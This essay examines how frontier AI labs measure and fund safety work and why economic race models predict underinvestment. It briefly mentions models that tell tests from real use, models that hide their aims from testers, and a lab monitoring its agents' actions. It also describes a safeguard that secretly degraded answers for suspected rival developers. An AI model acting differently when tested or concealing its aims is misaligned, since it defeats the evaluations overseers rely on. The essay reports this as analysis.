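# AI Safety Spending Under Commercial Pressure: What Companies Spend and Whether It Is Too Little

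## What counts as safety spending, and what "too little" means

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, investors and the technical lead, and they decide how much of their money, staff, computing power and time goes into safety work, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the rest goes into serving customers and into capability research, which aims to make models more able, faster or cheaper. Critics worry that competition leaves too little for safety. Checking this requires defining terms first, because the people who argue about it often count different things as safety spending and do not all mean the same thing by "too little".

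### The kinds of safety work

Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, and to check whether it does. Other staff test models for dangerous capabilities, usually before release. For example, they test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Safeguards are measures around a deployed model, such as classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers. Monitoring means watching what models do in use, including use by the lab itself. Security means protecting the lab's systems and model files against theft and intrusion.

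One kind of safety work often leads to spending on another. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report also warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a given amount of testing probably provides less assurance than it used to.

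The mix of staff and computing also varies a good deal between kinds of safety work. Theoretical alignment research mostly requires salaries, whereas large-scale monitoring mostly requires chips. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of Anthropic's figures on monitoring. One system checks the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions. Another system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and passes the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers.

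Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, treats safety, security and robustness as separate dimensions. Security spending is hard to classify as safety spending, because a lab with no interest in public safety would still guard its model files to stop rivals from copying them.

### Why people dispute the boundary

Security is one example of mixed-purpose work, which makes a model both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions is a more contested example. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. Developers then train it to do what users ask, typically using examples of good responses and people's choices between rival answers. This makes the model safer in one obvious sense, but it also produces the product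 that the lab sells.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arguments for and against counting training on human preferences as safety work. Supporters argue that a powerful system could do great damage if it granted requests literally and missed the intention, as in the story of King Midas. They add that making a system easy to direct is different from making it capable. Opponents argue that people prefer clever assistants to stupid ones, so this training also pushes a model toward competence. They add that the preferences are largely about business tasks, such as summarising documents or completing code.

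Ren and colleagues thought that such arguments settle little, so they measured how alignment scores relate to capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their rankings on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. On MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions. The rank correlation with capability was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena and 78.7% for MT-Bench. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated any correlation under 40% as low.

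So MT-Bench behaves like another capability test, and Chatbot Arena nearly does too. A better score on either test therefore doesn't prove that the money spent to achieve it went to safety, though instruction training might still remove dangerous failures that neither test detects.

Several people have proposed rules for separating safety work from capability work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends asking whether research improves the balance between safety and capabilities, which excludes techniques that merely raise both together. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule that counts anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose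 of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They choose a narrower definition, but would still rather misclassify safety work as capability work than the reverse.

Those strict rules come from people who want to slow capability research and expect companies to relabel it as safety. A lab describing its own efforts to the public has an incentive to define safety more broadly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring labs to publish whatever their safety computing produces, so that auditors need not decide which research counts as safety. A lab gains little by passing off capability research as safety if its rivals can read the results.

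The choice of counting rule can greatly change a lab's reported safety share, even when the reporting is honest. Suppose a lab's research budget is 5% pure safety work, 15% mixed-purpose work and 80% capability research. Its safety share is 5% under Dean and Larsen's rule and 20% under a more generous rule that also counts the mixed-purpose work.

### Money, staff, computing power and time

A safety share is safety work as a fraction of some total, and it is meaningless unless the total is stated. Safety work can be measured in money, staff, compute or time. Compute is the use of AI chips, which labs measure in chip-hours or dollars. Research compute is the part used to build and study models rather than serve customers. Time mainly means the weeks a finished model waits while people test it.

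Safety's shares of staff, compute and money can differ widely within one company. Suppose an imaginary lab has 1,000 research staff who cost $1 million each, and $9 billion worth of research compute. If 150 of the staff work on safety and use 6% of the compute, safety gets 15% of the staff but only 6.9% of the money, because compute makes up 90% of the total cost. A press officer could accurately cite the 15% figure, and a critic the 6% figure.

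A similar gap probably exists in real labs. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家 reported that the company cautioned against treating this figure as a measure of its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. That caveat is plausible, although it also serves Anthropic's interests.

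Compute is still worth counting, mainly because outsiders have some hope of checking it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's reason, which is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Chip use is logged, but a researcher who divides the day between safety and product work may leave no record of the split.

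Time is the easiest of the four to overlook. A lab that cuts its testing period from eight weeks to two can keep the same safety staff and chips, so its safety budget will look unchanged. Some outsiders count publications as a substitute for all four because publications are visible to anyone. But the share of papers about safety doesn't measure the share of working hours spent on it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which classifies the labs' research output by title, also warns that the labs' lists differ in kind, because an entry in an index of papers is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page.

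A lab's safety share depends as much on the total used as on what is counted. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the disclosure they would like labs to publish. In it, capability research takes 64% of all compute, other research 4%, safeguard classifiers 4% and customers most of the remainder, with some chips idle. Research without capability benefits is therefore 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute. Adding the classifiers, which do safety work but are not research, raises the share of all compute to 8%. These figures only loosely measure safety spending, because on Westover and Sheffield's definition some narrow product development also falls outside capability research.

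Growth brings in a further complication, since a share can fall while the amount rises. Say a lab's budget triples from 100 to 300 while its safety share drops from 10% to 6%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 100 | 300 |
| Safety share | 10% | 6% |
| Safety spending | 10 | 18 |
| Everything else | 90 | 282 |

The lab now spends 18 on safety instead of 10, an increase of 80%, while its spending on everything else has more than tripled. Whether this is an improvement depends on the kind of safety work. If the task is a research problem of fixed size, 18 gets the lab closer to solving it than 10 did. If the task grows with the business, as monitoring does when customers run three times as many agents, the lab may be falling behind. And if the cost of researchers and chips doubles in the meantime, 18 buys only what 9 bought before.

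### Four terms for the argument about incentives

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm, while the lab that chose how thoroughly to test the model may bear little of it.

A public good is something others can benefit from without paying for it or using it up. Published safety findings are the usual example here. Once a lab publishes a method for catching deceptive models, every rival can use it for free.

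The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with a less safe one. Stanford HAI notes recent research in which gains in safety came with losses in accuracy, which a customer who wants accuracy would notice. Classifiers that need their own chips and a month of testing before release are also alignment taxes.

Safety spending is socially optimal when one more dollar brings society one dollar of benefit. Suppose the first million dollars of testing prevents $5 million of harm, the second $3 million, the third $1 million and the fourth $500,000. Society does best if the lab spends $3 million. But a lab that would bear only a fifth of the harm saves itself $1 million with the first million and $600,000 with the second, so if it considers only its own narrow interest, it spends $1 million. Economic models of the shortfall start from gaps like this one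 and add competitors.

### Three claims that "neglected" can make

People who say that labs neglect safety may mean that spending is below the socially optimal level. To show that, they need to estimate how much harm the next dollar would prevent, for everyone and not only for the lab, and what that dollar would have achieved elsewhere. Theory can indicate that a lab has incentives to spend less than it should, but estimating the size of the gap requires measurements. A low share of spending on safety does not show the size of the gap either. If safety researchers run out of useful experiments at 5% of a lab's chips, then 5% may be the right amount of compute, and a lab that devotes 30% may still fall short if the next dollar would prevent ten dollars of harm.

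"Too little" can also mean that a company spends less than it promised. Checking this is more a job for auditors than economists, and it requires a promise with an amount, a unit and a date, plus a trustworthy record of what the company then did. A company that spends a 6% share has spent too little in this sense if it promised 10%, but not if it promised 5% or never named a figure.

Promises that precise are hard to find. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these are plans for managing risk rather than budgets, and most such efforts are voluntary. Anthropic maintains a public page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, and a separate log of changes to its dated goals. One goal, due on 30 September 2026, concerned working under extreme security practices. On 19 October the company wrote that it believed it had "broadly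 achieved the substantive components", and that it had not focused on matching physical security controls, "in favor of other work". This is unusually candid, but the company is judging its own delivery and gives no sum of money. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports, which would at least make a promise about compute testable.

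The hardest claim to support is that spending is below what would bring risk down to an acceptable level. Anyone making it has to say what level is acceptable and to whom, and estimate both the present risk and how far additional spending would lower it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives an example of how the last estimate might be made. In its economic model, shifting compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Most people would consider even 14% far too high. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results illustrate a method and don't measure the actual risk.

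A lab can also spend the socially optimal amount on safety and still run an unacceptable risk. This would happen if more money would achieve almost nothing because nobody knew how to use it to make the system safer. The remedy would then have to be slower development, or not building the system, instead of a larger safety budget.

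## Why economic models predict too little safety

Competing labs could provide less safety than is socially optimal for three reasons. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on outsiders, rivals can use a lab's safety findings without paying, and a lab that takes extra time may lose its position in the race. Economists and AI researchers have modelled these incentives, focusing on the race. Their models help show the direction of each incentive's effect, but they use assumed numbers rather than data on labs' spending. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and based its concern on economic principles and studies of other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still presents the mismatch between developers' incentives and thorough risk management only as something people have argued.

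### Three causes of a shortfall

Harm to outsiders is an externality, like pollution. Suppose a lab could spend an extra $100 million on safety and reduce the expected harm from its models by $1 billion. Society would gain $900 million on net. But if the lab bears only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would save only $50 million, so it would decline to do the work. It would have to bear 10% of the harm to break even.

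Several features of AI probably keep that percentage low. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to pin on one company. Others may fall on future generations, who can't sue the company or stop buying its products. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that a company pays for precautions now, while the benefits are distant and hard to quantify.

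Safety knowledge raises a different problem, because a published finding is a public good. Economists usually credit Paul Samuelson with the condition for supplying a public good efficiently. Work should continue until the marginal benefits to everyone who gains, added together, equal the marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

The benefits add up because everyone can use the same finding at once. A firm that considers only its own accounts stops spending where its own marginal benefit equals marginal cost, MBᵢ = MC, normally well before the combined marginal benefit falls to that level. Suppose a method for catching deceptive models would cost $30 million to develop and be worth $20 million to each of five labs. Together the labs would gain $100 million, before counting any benefit to the public, yet no single lab would pay for it. If the method were worth $40 million to each, any of them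 would pay if no other lab did, but each would prefer to wait for another to publish.

The race makes safety work more expensive. Suppose the $100 million of safety work also delays the lab's next model, and the delay lowers its chance of winning a $10 billion prize by 2 percentage points. That is an expected loss of $200 million, which brings the total cost of the work to $300 million. A lab that bears 20% of the harm gains only $200 million from the work, so it declines, though it would have gone ahead without the race.

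Society doesn't lose that $200 million, because a rival wins the prize instead. So the race makes safety work cost the lab three times what it costs society, and the lab would have to bear 30% of the harm before the work paid for itself.

### Cutting precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race on its own, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

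A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the lower safety level raises the risk of disaster by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), if that is below 1, and the probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). This probability rises with the number of teams because each team is less likely to win, which reduces its expected loss from lowering safety, while doing so still raises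 its chance of winning by the same amount.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the 60% to 20%. A higher µ also helps, because the outcome of the race then depends more on natural ability and less on skimping on safety.

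In this model, safety is highest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its own precautions.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger either. When teams know only their own capabilities, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

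Racing leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and gives a formula for each firm's expected payoff. For the five ignorant teams in the table, the expected payoff is 0.08 each. If all five took full precautions, each would still win one race in five, and its expected payoff would be 0.20. But any one of them could then raise its own payoff further by cutting its precautions a little.

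Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, treat this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting. In their model, each of two companies can either cooperate, by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, or defect. Whether a company should cooperate depends on its payoff in each of the four possible outcomes and on p, the probability that the other company will cooperate.

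Suppose, as an invented example, that a company gets 10 if both cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone, 8 if it defects alone and 4 if both defect. If p is the probability that the other company cooperates, it should cooperate when 10p is more than 8p + 4(1 − p), which is when p is above two thirds. If a penalty lowers the payoff from defecting alone to 6, p only has to exceed one half. But if the payoff from defecting alone is 12, defecting is better however likely the other company is to cooperate, and the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

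Askell and colleagues use this comparison to derive five factors that favour cooperation: trust, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a worse outcome when everyone defects.

Much therefore depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that it is, arguing that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, racing is against a racer's own interests. Askell and colleagues also caution that their simple one-shot game probably makes the problem look harder than it is, because companies meet repeatedly and can build trust and retaliate.

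### More firms and cheaper chips

Market structure and the price of chips also affect how companies divide their resources. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy compute and split it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. In the main version, any company can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. If no disaster happens, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the losers get nothing. If one does happen, every company suffers a loss. Companies pay for their compute either way.

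Performance p grows with the compute X_p that a company devotes to it, and the odds s of avoiding a disaster depend on both kinds of spending:

p = B × X_p^β  and  s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here A and B are constants, and α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute. θ, the model's version of the alignment tax, measures how much harder safety becomes as systems become more powerful. When compute gets cheaper, companies buy more of it for both safety and performance. If α and β are both 0.5 and a company doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19% when θ is 0.5 but fall by 16% when θ is 1.5. For identical companies, cheaper compute reduces safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

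A safety budget can double while safety gets worse. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models, and it may well differ between kinds of risk.

Jensen and colleagues also looked at subsidies. A large enough subsidy to one company makes disaster as unlikely as desired, because the company gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can backfire by making two rivals evenly matched, even when the money goes to the company that takes safety somewhat more seriously. They found the equilibria by computer, so some of these results are patterns in the cases they tried, not general theorems.

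*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting to AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are divided among more firms in the model, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

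They also found that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that if other firms are racing, a catastrophe will hit a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they may also make it safer, because each firm can then pursue both speed and safety, but above the critical number they make it riskier.

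The result about fragmentation is a weaker argument for having fewer labs than it seems, because it assumes a fixed pool of resources, and concentration could enlarge that pool. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, agree that competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research. But they argue that a few large companies with monopoly profits could gather money, chips and talent faster than many small ones, and so build dangerous capabilities sooner. Those companies might also gain more influence over their regulators.

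### Firms that can watch and respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once. Real labs see at least some of what their rivals do, and can speed up or slow down in response. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a standstill) to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions are prepared, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

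While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk generally grows as that firm gets further above the threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

The outcome depends on how the hazard (the rate at which disaster tends to occur during a race) compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

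Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, in which they advance no faster than safety does. A firm that races alone earns at least as much as it would if both raced, and it faces the same danger because the distance above the threshold depends only on the leader. Its rival's caution therefore gives it no reason to slow down.

When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the firms can settle into either racing or pacing. Both would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one numerical example with a hazard of 0.9 and a rival that always races, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races throughout. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the leader racing.

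Above 1, slowing down briefly benefits a firm even if its rival never slows down, so a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium. Pacing is an equilibrium, but the firms may still race if they start far above the threshold, because safety would take too long to catch up.

This complicates the idea of a race to the bottom, because greater danger makes self-interested firms more careful, at least if they recognise it and it threatens their own profits. The worrying dangers are those small enough for the firms to accept but large for everyone else. The model also takes the speed of safety progress as given, so it can't show whether firms would fund enough safety research. But slower safety progress favours racing, so if labs underfund safety research because rivals can use it for free, they also make the race harder to stop.

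Secrecy also makes pacing harder. When Fudenberg and Koh let the firms in their model hide new capabilities until deployment, a longer delay before deployment allowed a firm that cheated to build a larger lead before its rival could react. At intermediate hazards, firms could sustain pacing only if the delay was short enough.

Armstrong and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about information, and the difference depends on whether firms can respond to each other. If firms choose only once, knowing a rival's capability mostly helps them judge how much safety they need to sacrifice. If they can respond, they can also use that knowledge to detect a rival that stops cooperating on safety. Frontier labs seem closer to the second case because they release new models repeatedly, although one decisive breakthrough would be more like the first.

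### How much speed the contest adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each incentive contributes. The paper adds rivals to Gan's earlier model of how one lab should allocate its compute. Three identical labs each choose what share of their compute to put into capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety, and the rest goes to serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

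In the model, a catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys everything all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. Labs acting together would accept a reduction of 0.25% a month, which is just enough to compensate for receiving their earnings later. A racing lab requires about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points compensate for the same discounting, 0.50 arise because the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its research adds, and 7.5 arise because delay puts it at a disadvantage in the contest over the prize. With N labs, a discount rate r, a prize share π and a sensitivity κ of the contest to arrival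 dates, the reduction a racing lab requires is Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, replacing the race for the prize with a lottery closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab must first count all of the hazard that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other, so the 91% should not be read as the share of the danger that the contest causes. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

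The starting assumptions matter at least as much. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest's average contribution drops to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger contributor.

The strength of the contest, κ, wasn't measured independently either. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then chose the κ that produces that share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever speed the other incentives don't explain. If the contest is half as decisive, the labs put only 8% of their compute into capability research and the risk is 49%. The contest could be less decisive if customers readily switch to a better model that arrives later. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may bring little or no advantage in AI, since latecomers can learn from the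 leader's research and mistakes.

A safety budget reduces risk much less when labs can offset it by going faster. In one of Gan's experiments, every lab has to raise its safety share of compute from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

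In the other experiment, one lab alone slows down to the coordinated pace. Its rivals respond by cutting research from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, but in Gan's model this response is far from sufficient.

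Gan finds one other way to slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would be fully exposed to the hazard its research increased. The labs would then choose the same pace as if they had coordinated. In practice, labs keep some findings private and publish others late, and foreign rivals can also read what is published.

Even the coordinated pace may be too fast for the public, because Gan's common rule maximises the labs' combined value and leaves out everyone else's losses.

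### Which results survive weaker assumptions

All of these models make safety compete with speed or performance, but in practice it doesn't always. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be zero or negative, as it might be for driverless cars that nobody would buy unless they were safe. In that case, cheaper compute improves safety, and helping the weaker company no longer sets off a race to the bottom. In the worked example, safety work would no longer cause a loss of position, because it wouldn't delay anything.

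The other two causes would still apply. A lab would do too little about dangers that its customers don't notice, and rivals could use its findings for free. Askell and colleagues note that the race can also lead to too little safety without a strict conflict between safety and speed, as long as a dollar spent on safety adds less speed than the same dollar spent elsewhere. This seems likely for at least some safeguards, such as classifiers that need their own chips. It is less clear for mixed-purpose work such as instruction training, which a racing lab would do anyway.

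Most of the models already account for a second objection, that the owners of AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, it ends all profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a loss common to all players cancels out when each decides whether to race. For example, if a rival's system will arrive anyway and carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a lab that withdraws still faces that risk.

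That argument is too strong if a lab's own restraint lowers the total risk. The lab then has a selfish reason to hold back, which is why a high hazard can stop the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion causes $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders bear at most 5% of the damage financially, though they may also fear for their lives. Shared danger therefore narrows the gap between private and social interests but doesn't close it. Competition also still adds risk. In Gan's model, labs that count all of the hazard from their own research run a 33% risk, compared with 6% under a common rule.

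Leaders may also care about more than money. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case that they don't find plausible, and they worry that describing companies this way could make it come true. A leader who wants to avoid harming people takes some of the harm to outsiders into account and may publish safety findings because they do good elsewhere, which weakens both of those causes of underspending.

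Leaders' good intentions could make the race safer or more dangerous. They reduce the danger most when leaders also trust one another. A leader who cares deeply about how AI turns out, and thinks a rival would handle it badly, has high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. In their model, with five teams that know nothing about capabilities and µ = 2, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 increases the probability of disaster from 20% to 60%.

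Outsiders can't easily tell which motives drive AI companies. Some AI company leaders warn about catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions in development. They may be sincere, but Bueno de Mesquita points out in the UChicago Harris article that firms could also support common rules out of self-interest, because the rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors.

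## When customers, courts and reputation make safety pay

A lab that cares only about profit will still pay for safety work that brings in more than it costs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the company had tried to show "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If that is possible, competition could push labs toward safety, the opposite of what the race models predict.

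### What buyers will pay for

The argument that safety pays is strongest when the customer is also the victim. Suppose a bank wants a model to answer its customers' questions. Wrong answers, insults and leaks of account data would all cost the bank money, and it can test for at least the first two before it signs a contract. If a more reliable model would save the bank $5 million a year, the bank will pay up to that much more for it each year. A lab that can provide the improvement for $1 million will do so, and its rivals will have to match it or lose the bank's business. This leaves no externality to correct, because the bank's losses affect what it will pay the lab.

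A reputation for safety can also help a lab hire. The State of AI, a news site, describes a researcher, Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation. Coxon later said the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

Buyers have much less reason to pay for safety they can't observe. The bank doesn't know whether the lab spent eight weeks or two on testing, or whether the tests would have caught a model that hides its aims. Every lab can describe its testing as thorough, so a lab that really does more can't easily charge more for it.

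Safety work that protects outsiders may not sell even when buyers fully understand it. A classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons protects the public, but a bank that uses it mostly notices the occasional harmless question it blocks by mistake. Some safety work helps both customers and the public. A model that admits when it has failed at a task is more useful to the bank and easier for the lab to supervise. But a lab that only wants profit will stop improving this honesty when customers stop paying for more of it, even if the public would still benefit.

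*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a 2026 essay, contrasts two episodes at Anthropic. Early that year the company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It lost a $200 million contract, but the dispute was very public, and the press covered it as a story about trust. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May. SaferAI, which grades AI developers' risk management, had earlier cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, with no apparent effect on investors.

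The essay concludes that the market rewards visible safety measures but not restraint in training. Anthropic's valuation is weak evidence that its refusal helped it commercially, because its revenue was growing very fast at the time. The claim that a bad grade does little commercial harm is more plausible, since no customer's contract depended on the grade.

Disclosure can expose some hidden choices. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, a 319-page document released with it described a safeguard that secretly made answers worse if the model classified someone as using it to develop a rival's frontier system. Researchers found the passage within hours. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and began telling users when the restriction applied. Disclosure worked here because the company had written the safeguard down and because it affected users directly, whereas a test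 that a lab skips leaves no such evidence.

Buyers also weigh safety against price and quality. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said that some open models were just as good. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to data-retention issues with Fable, unpopular versions of its Opus model and a strong new model from OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for safety evidently didn't make up for these problems.

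### Who pays and who gains in Tsoy's model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety work a company would do for profit alone when it supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In the paper's example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Such accidents cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation, but in the main version of Tsoy's model they cost the provider nothing directly.

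The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety data, n, to train its model on.
2. The provider and each agency bargain over an access fee.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety data of its own, k, to add.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell.

An agency's cost per sale, before fees, is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b sets the size of the avoidable accident costs, and β measures how quickly safety data reduces them. The provider's data is less relevant to an agency's work than the agency's own data, so ρ is between 0 and 1. But the provider's data helps every agency, and agencies don't benefit from each other's data.

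Each agency has a preferred total amount of safety training:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the cost of one unit of data, and A measures how much an agency's profit rises when its cost per sale falls. If the provider supplies less than k_m, the agency makes up the difference. If the provider supplies more, the agency adds nothing.

Because the agencies compete, A is larger than the industry's gain from the same cut in costs. An agency that cuts its accident costs earns more on each sale and also takes sales from its rivals, but the sales it takes are only a transfer within the industry. For five agencies whose services have a similarity of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that 57 cents of every dollar an agency gains from cutting its accident costs comes from its rivals. If β is 1, each agency's preferred safety level is 53% above the level that would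 maximise the industry's profit.

Customers benefit as well, so that isn't necessarily too much safety. In the same example, the agencies fall about 3% short of the level that maximises the sum of customers' gains and company profits. If the similarity is 0.8, they overshoot it by about 9%. Neither figure includes direct harm to customers from accidents.

More competition can still lower the absolute level of safety, because each agency sells less and gains less from each improvement. At a similarity of 0.5, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's preferred safety level by 17%. The industry's optimum falls further, so the preferred level goes from 15% above the optimum to 53% above it.

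A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so they will pay higher fees for it, but the provider usually captures only part of the extra value. Suppose additional safety work would cost the provider $1 million and be worth $300,000 to each of five agencies. If the provider can collect only half of that $1.5 million total in fees, it gets $750,000 and doesn't do the work. The agencies would be better off if they paid for it jointly, but each bargains separately, after the provider has made its choice.

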